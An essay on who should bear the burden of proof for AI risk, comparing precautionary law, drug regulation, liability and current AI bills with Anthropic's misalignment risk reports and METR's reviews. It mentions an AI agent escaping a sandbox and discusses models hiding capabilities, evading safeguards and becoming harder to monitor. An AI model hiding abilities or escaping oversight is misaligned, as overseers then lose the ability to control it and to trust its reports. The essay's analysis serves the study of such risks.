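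Häggström replied that the physicists Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano had examined the danger from CERN's collider and given strong arguments that its probability was small, and that nobody had done the same for AI. His reply doesn't fully answer Dubhashi's question, because physicists can't write a paper about every imaginable danger.

The law distinguishes the burden of producing evidence from the burden of persuasion, and the same distinction can help here. Someone who warns of a danger should first have to produce some evidence, such as a plausible mechanism or a relevant incident. Just saying "you can't prove it won't happen" would fail this test, as Andreessen wants. After that, whoever wants to create the risk should have to persuade the rest of us that it is below the threshold. Critics of advanced AI have met the burden of production, because they have described a mechanism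 in some detail and an AI agent has already escaped from a sandbox. The developer of a program that only corrects spelling shouldn't have to prove that it won't end the world, because critics have produced no such evidence about it.

This arrangement works best if people can improve their estimates of the risk. *Why They Disagree*, by Özgecan Koçak, Phanish Puranam and Nghi Truong, offers some hope that they can. The paper uses language models to break down arguments from the Lex Fridman podcast, including 209 conclusions about existential risk. It compares more than 9,000 pairs of optimistic and pessimistic arguments and finds that the two sides differ mainly in their forecasts and their beliefs about causes. LeCun and Yampolskiy, for example, both consider human extinction unacceptable. LeCun expects personal AI assistants to block manipulative AI much as spam filters block junk mail. Researchers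 could start to test this prediction now by measuring how often an assistant stops a more capable AI from deceiving its user.

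## Where do laws and laboratories place the burden of proof?

Long before AI, governments had to decide who must prove what about medicines, chemicals and nuclear tests. Their rules differ most when the evidence is inconclusive. Some stop an activity until someone shows it is safe enough, while others let it continue until someone shows it does harm.

### The precautionary principle

The precautionary principle is a rule for dealing with dangers that science has not confirmed. Its best-known weak form is in the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations summit in 1992. Under the Declaration, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. The Declaration does not specify who bears the burden of proof.

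The strong form of the precautionary principle requires whoever wants to carry out an activity to prove that it is safe. A group of scientists, lawyers and campaigners endorsed this form in the 1998 Wingspread Statement. Suppose a factory wants to release a new chemical into a river, and two small studies link the chemical to dead fish. Under the weak form, the government may restrict the chemical before anyone has confirmed the link, while the strong form keeps it out of the river until the factory shows that it is harmless.

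The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that the strong form of the precautionary principle, applied consistently, forbids everything, including precautions. Banning a pesticide may cause crops to fail, so the ban would need a proof of safety too. So would delaying AI, because people could die of diseases that AI would have cured. The objection is weaker if the principle covers only irreversible harm to everyone, because a delayed cure can still arrive, though too late for some patients.

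Christopher Weeramantry, a judge at the International Court of Justice, gave a different reason for putting the burden on whoever creates a risk. In 1995 New Zealand asked the court to act against French nuclear tests beneath Pacific atolls. The court dismissed the request because the earlier case New Zealand wanted to reopen was about atmospheric tests. Weeramantry dissented, arguing that a country threatened with irreversible damage may be unable to prove the danger because the party creating it may hold most of the information. France, unlike New Zealand, had studied the atolls from the inside.

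AI developers are in much the same position as France, since they hold their models, test results and incident records. But if the only problem is that one side has the information, a court or regulator can make that side disclose it. Reversing the burden matters more when even the developer doesn't know whether its AI is safe. The case for reversal then has to rest on the threshold that compares what people could lose with what they could gain.

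Later rulings did not go as far as Weeramantry. Europe relied on the precautionary principle to defend its ban on beef from cattle treated with growth hormones. In 1998 the Appellate Body of the World Trade Organization held that the principle did not override Europe's treaty duty to base the ban on a risk assessment. The United States and Canada had to make an initial case against the ban before Europe had to answer it. The principle did not by itself shift the burden of proof, and the International Court of Justice took the same view in 2010, in a dispute between Argentina and Uruguay over pulp mills on a shared river.

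Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that the precautionary principle is a general principle of international law and that, together with the human right to life, it obliges states to regulate AI to address the risk of human extinction. They don't claim that extinction is likely, only that nobody can rule it out, and they acknowledge that lawyers still debate the principle's exact scope. Even if they are right, a state could argue that it had met this obligation by passing a law that only required companies to publish their safety plans. Anyone who wants developers to bear the burden of proof would do better to write that into a statute.

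### Proof before sale or after harm

In 1937, more than a hundred Americans died after taking a medicine that its maker had dissolved in a poisonous liquid. The maker had not tested the medicine for safety, and no law required a test. The following year, Congress made companies submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug, but the application took effect after 60 days unless the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) objected. Since 1962, companies have needed the agency's approval and have also had to show that a drug works.

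Both laws required the company to produce evidence, but if no official reviewed it, the drug could be sold under the 1938 law and not under the 1962 law.

To get FDA approval for a drug, a company has to show that the risk is acceptable for a stated use, which is much easier than proving that the drug is harmless. The agency approves chemotherapy that makes patients seriously ill, for example, because the benefits outweigh the harm for people with cancer.

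Product liability law instead puts the burden of proof on the person harmed. A company can sell a toaster without anyone's permission. If the toaster burns down a kitchen, the owner has to show that it was probably defective and that the defect caused the fire. The prospect of paying damages gives the company a reason to be careful.

That incentive weakens when the harm is larger than the company. A firm worth $1 billion that causes $100 billion of damage can pay for only 1% of it, and nobody can sue after an extinction. Victims may also be unable to prove what went wrong inside a complicated product. The European Union's Product Liability Directive, which covers software and applies to products put on sale after 9 December 2026, addresses this second problem. A court can order a company to disclose evidence and can presume that the product is defective if the company refuses. It can also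 presume a defect if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the victim shows that a defect is likely. These rules remedy the imbalance that concerned Weeramantry, although the victim still has to go to court after the harm.

### What AI laws and proposals require

The Statement on Superintelligence, an open letter that the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, sets the most demanding test. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. More than 100,000 people have signed it, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, but it has no legal force. The requirement for public support is unusual because a developer with a perfect safety record would still have to wait if the public didn't want superintelligence.

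In 2024, Akash Wasil and colleagues proposed *affirmative safety*, under which developers of high-risk AI would have to show that their activities keep certain risks below thresholds set by a regulator. If the evidence were inconclusive, the AI would stay off. The developer would present the evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Britain has required safety cases from offshore oil operators since the 1990s, after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people. OpenAI has similarly proposed that laboratories demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold.

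In November 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed a less demanding plan. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines legislation for frontier AI, meaning the most capable models. Companies would have to assess the risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using it internally, and government agencies or licensed organizations would test the model. According to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026), Amodei wants the government to be able to block any training, internal use or release that presents "an unacceptable risk to the public".

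The company would therefore have to produce evidence, but the government would apparently have to justify blocking a model. If officials examined a model and remained undecided, the company could go ahead. The plan would also require a wait before a much stronger model could help build the next one. Amodei suggests perhaps 60 to 90 days. This would give evaluators time, but the wait would end whether or not anyone had shown the model to be safe.

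In October, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic was circulating in Congress. Under the draft, the government could block a model only by showing a court that there was an imminent catastrophic risk. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, calls the draft a variation on the Frontier Act, a bill on the same subject, and considers it stronger in some ways and weaker in others. The AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin objected that the draft set "an enormously high bar" for government action. The draft would also have overridden some state laws. That month, The Next Web reported that Anthropic had admitted the wording of this provision was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. Amodei later wrote that a federal law should mainly be "a floor rather than a ceiling" (quoted in Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in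 new essay*).

The word "imminent" matters as much as the word "catastrophic". Suppose evaluators find that a model is harmless itself but is helping to train a successor that has a 10% chance of escaping next year. If the developer had to show that the risk was below 0.1%, it would fail and the model would be stopped. But if the government had to convince a judge that catastrophe was imminent, it might fail on the same evidence, and the model could go ahead.

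One good reason to make it hard to block a model is that a government could otherwise use the power to punish companies it dislikes. Anthropic has itself clashed with the US Department of War. Amodei's November plan tries to prevent such abuse with a "well-defined administrative process" instead of such a high bar. This seems better because it restricts how officials decide without requiring them to wait until disaster is close.

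Existing laws require less than affirmative safety would. Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents, but not to get approval before release. The European Commission has had the power to enforce these duties since August 2026, and can restrict or recall a model if an evaluation raises "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk. The developer does bear the burden of proof in one respect, because the Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk, and a developer that disagrees has to argue otherwise.

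California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers frontier developers and places the most duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a safety framework, follow it, and summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk when they release a new frontier model. They face penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The law does not set a level of safety that models must meet.

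The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in 2025 would have prohibited releasing a model that created "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act that December on the understanding that legislators would amend it. The amended version, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, follows California's approach of requiring disclosure.

| Rule or proposal | Who has to show what | If the evidence is inconclusive | Status in early December 2026 |
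|---|---|---|---|
| Statement on Superintelligence | Supporters of development: scientific consensus on safety, and public support | Development stays banned | Open letter |
| Affirmative safety | Developer: risk below a regulator's threshold | AI stays off | Academic proposal |
| Amodei's plan | Government: unacceptable risk to the public | AI runs | Outline for a bill |
| Draft published by Politico | Government, in court: imminent catastrophic risk | AI runs | Draft under revision |
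| EU AI Act | Commission: serious and substantiated concern, before a recall | AI runs | In force |
| California's SB 53 | Developer: publishes its plans and assessments | AI runs | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act | Developer: publishes its plans and assessments | AI runs | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| Product liability | Victim: a defect that caused harm | Victim gets nothing | In force |

Stanton reports that federal AI legislation has largely stalled. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January and have promised a comprehensive bill, but President Trump could veto it.

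### Regulatory capture and impossible tests

*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that Amodei's proposals were coolly received outside Anthropic. According to the Axios article *AI leaders beg*, David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. If a safety case cost $20 million, a company with $20 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of its revenue on it, while a start-up with $40 million would spend half. The large company might welcome a rule requiring safety cases because it would keep the start-up out of the market.

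A threshold like California's $500 million reduces this danger because start-ups below it escape the heaviest duties, but companies just above it would still face the largest costs relative to their revenue. Amodei's speed limits would also hold back whichever company was in the lead, so a market leader that only wanted to stay ahead would have little reason to want them. Lotz reports that Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks and adopted its own 14-day waiting period. Those steps are evidence of sincerity, though a sincere company can still propose rules that suit it.

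A company can benefit from a rule that is expensive for its rivals or from one that rarely allows the government to stop it. Critics worried about regulatory capture should therefore examine the standard of proof as well as the cost of compliance. Calvin's complaint about the October draft concerned the government's limited power to stop a company. Sacks and Calvin both suspect Anthropic of shaping the law to suit itself, but Sacks thinks its proposals would regulate too much, while Calvin thinks they would regulate too little.

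The Statement on Superintelligence and the strictest versions of affirmative safety face a different objection. If nobody can pass a test, it amounts to a ban. Scientists might never agree that superintelligence is safe unless they can study one, and the Statement would prohibit building one to study. Some of its signatories may accept that result, but lawmakers who adopt such a test should acknowledge that it is a ban and defend it as one.

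Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, agrees that safety claims should carry a heavy burden of proof, but sets no numerical target like aviation's one failure in a billion hours, because AI has no comparable accident statistics. Navaie proposes that the standard of evidence should rise as the possible harm becomes more severe and harder to reverse, and that outsiders should be able to check the evidence. Developers could meet this standard, but without a number, they and their critics will disagree about when they have met it.

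Even a test that companies can pass may delay or block useful products. The economist Sam Peltzman calculated in 1973 that about 40 new drugs a year reached the American market before the 1962 law and about 16 a year after it. Some of the missing drugs were probably useless, but others might have saved lives. The comparison with drugs supports a strict test for AI only if the disasters the test prevents outweigh the benefits it delays. That is plausible for a superintelligence that could escape, but much less so for a program that reads X-rays.

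Asking companies to argue for their own safety also has a problem. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The right people had been responsible for proving that the aircraft was safe, but nobody had made them do so. They wrote a safety case but missed the danger. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that they had assumed from the start that the aircraft was "safe anyway".

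### Anthropic's risk report and METR's review

Anthropic publishes documents that resemble safety cases, and outsiders have reviewed several of them. The first was *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, in which Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) examined whether the company's models might act against people's intentions in ways that contributed to a later catastrophe. They concluded that the risk was very low but not entirely negligible.

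Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, deals with newer models. A blog post about it, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that the company raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Misalignment means that an AI has goals or tendencies that its developers didn't intend. The argument about it has eight claims, and the main line of reasoning runs roughly as follows:

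1. The models are unlikely to have strong abilities that they have hidden from Anthropic.
2. The misalignment that Anthropic knows about is expected to do little harm.
3. Severe misalignment that affects everything a model does, and that Anthropic has missed, is very unlikely.
4. Severe misalignment that appears only in certain situations is also expected to do little harm.
5. If a model did try to cause a catastrophe, safeguards would probably prevent it.

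The third claim rests on four kinds of evidence: experience with earlier models, experiments with training processes designed to produce misalignment, the way Anthropic trained the new models, and tests of their behaviour. If this claim is false, Anthropic is less confident about the last step, and considers it only "somewhat likely" that a catastrophe from undetected, pervasive misalignment would be prevented. It also lists ways the whole argument could be wrong, including that abilities might change suddenly as models grow.

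METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, reviewed this argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) judged that Anthropic was probably right that the risk was low. But their main reason was the models' limited capabilities, rather than the quality of the company's training or safeguards. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one.

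Jurkovic and colleagues accepted Anthropic's conclusion about the models of July 2026, but did not accept that its methods could rule out misalignment. These findings are consistent, because a conclusion can be right even if the method behind it is flawed. A teacher can similarly accept a student's correct answer to a sum, despite mistakes in the working, without trusting the student's method on the next problem.

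Whether Anthropic met its burden therefore depends on what it had to prove. Evidence of the models' limitations might be enough to show that these particular models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe, but Anthropic would have failed if it had to show that they had no dangerous motives. A regulator that asked for a safety case without specifying which claim it had to support could mistake evidence that a model is unlikely to cause a catastrophe for evidence that it has no dangerous motives.

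Jurkovic and colleagues call their review "relatively lightweight" and based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, though it removed nothing. The company has since begun working with evaluators whose access is closer to that of its employees.

Weeramantry's problem returned in another form when METR got more access. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR's researchers saw extensive private data on how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. They were free to publish their overall conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative because it might help competitors. That concern is legitimate, but the redactions prevent readers from checking METR's reasoning, so they have to trust it. Drug regulators handle the same difficulty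 by reading trade secrets in confidence and then making the decision themselves, whereas METR can see some of the secrets but has no power to decide.

Independent checks, including reviews like METR's, may be rare in this field. Navaie examined ten papers on AI alignment and found that none cited an outside replication or audit of its main claim, though ten papers are too few to measure how common such checks are.

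### Why arguments from limited capability expire

In a 2024 paper on safety cases, Joshua Clymer and colleagues distinguished four ways to argue that an AI won't cause a catastrophe. A developer can argue that the AI is unable to, that outside controls would stop it, that it is trustworthy enough not to try, or that credible AI advisers judge it to be safe. The first, the argument from limited capability, is attractive because it doesn't depend on the AI's motives.

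To see why this argument expires, suppose a catastrophe requires three things. The AI must have dangerous motives (with probability m), be capable of causing a catastrophe (c), and get past the safeguards (s). If each probability takes the earlier conditions as given, the risk is

m × c × s.

If m is 10%, c is 1% and s is 50%, the risk is 0.05%, which would pass a threshold of 0.1%. If a later model has the same motives and safeguards but c has risen to 90%, the risk is 4.5%, which is 90 times as high and fails the test. To bring it back to 0.05%, the developer would have to reduce the product of m and s by a factor of 90. In practice s would probably rise as well, because a more capable AI is better at getting past safeguards.

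The second result could not have been predicted from the first. When risk is low because c is small, m and s can have almost any values, so the developer can have a good record for years without learning whether its alignment training works. The argument therefore cannot support permanent containment of advanced AI, because the developer can no longer rely on the system's general lack of ability.

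The argument expires when the developer trains a new model or gives the old one better tools. It doesn't expire just because time passes, since a model's limitations mostly stay the same if the model and everything connected to it do, although users may discover better ways to use it. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) notes that Anthropic meant its conclusion to cover future models too, but only within a specified scope. That is the right way to use such an argument, provided that somebody checks when a model has moved outside the scope.

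How long the argument stays valid depends on the margin of safety and the speed of progress. If a model would need two more years of progress at the old pace to become dangerous, doubling the pace leaves one year. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. The models it judged low-risk dated from mid-July, and its review of the misalignment argument came out on 20 October, about fourteen weeks later. At the doubled pace, models improve as much in that time as they used to in twenty-eight weeks.

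The argument in METR's reviews changed over a year. In October 2025, METR agreed that the risk from Claude Opus 4 was low, partly because of the model's limited capabilities. In March 2026, METR (2026) agreed that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was very low, but it found several of the supporting claims weak and relied partly on the model's record in public use. By October 2026, Anthropic had raised its rating from "very low" to "low", and METR accepted the new rating mainly because of limited capability.

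The tests that measure these limits also become less useful as models improve. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* says that the company's best task-based tests of whether AI can automate research have saturated, meaning that models now score too high for the tests to distinguish between them. A developer can cite a failed test as evidence that a model lacks an ability, but once the model passes, the developer needs a harder test or a different argument.

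METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but said the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. On 10 November, Anthropic announced in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones.

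Once developers can no longer argue that an AI is safe because its capabilities are limited, they have to rely more on arguments about controls and the AI's motives. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. Those arguments could still work, but developers should start building them while the capability argument holds.

The rule for what happens in the meantime is therefore important. Calvin complains that the third version of Anthropic's safety policy abandoned a commitment to slow down or stop if the company couldn't provide enough assurance. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei defends the change as necessary for flexibility. Under affirmative safety, a developer whose argument had expired would have to keep its next model switched off until it had a new argument. Under the draft that Politico published, the developer could switch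 the model on and wait for the government to go to court.
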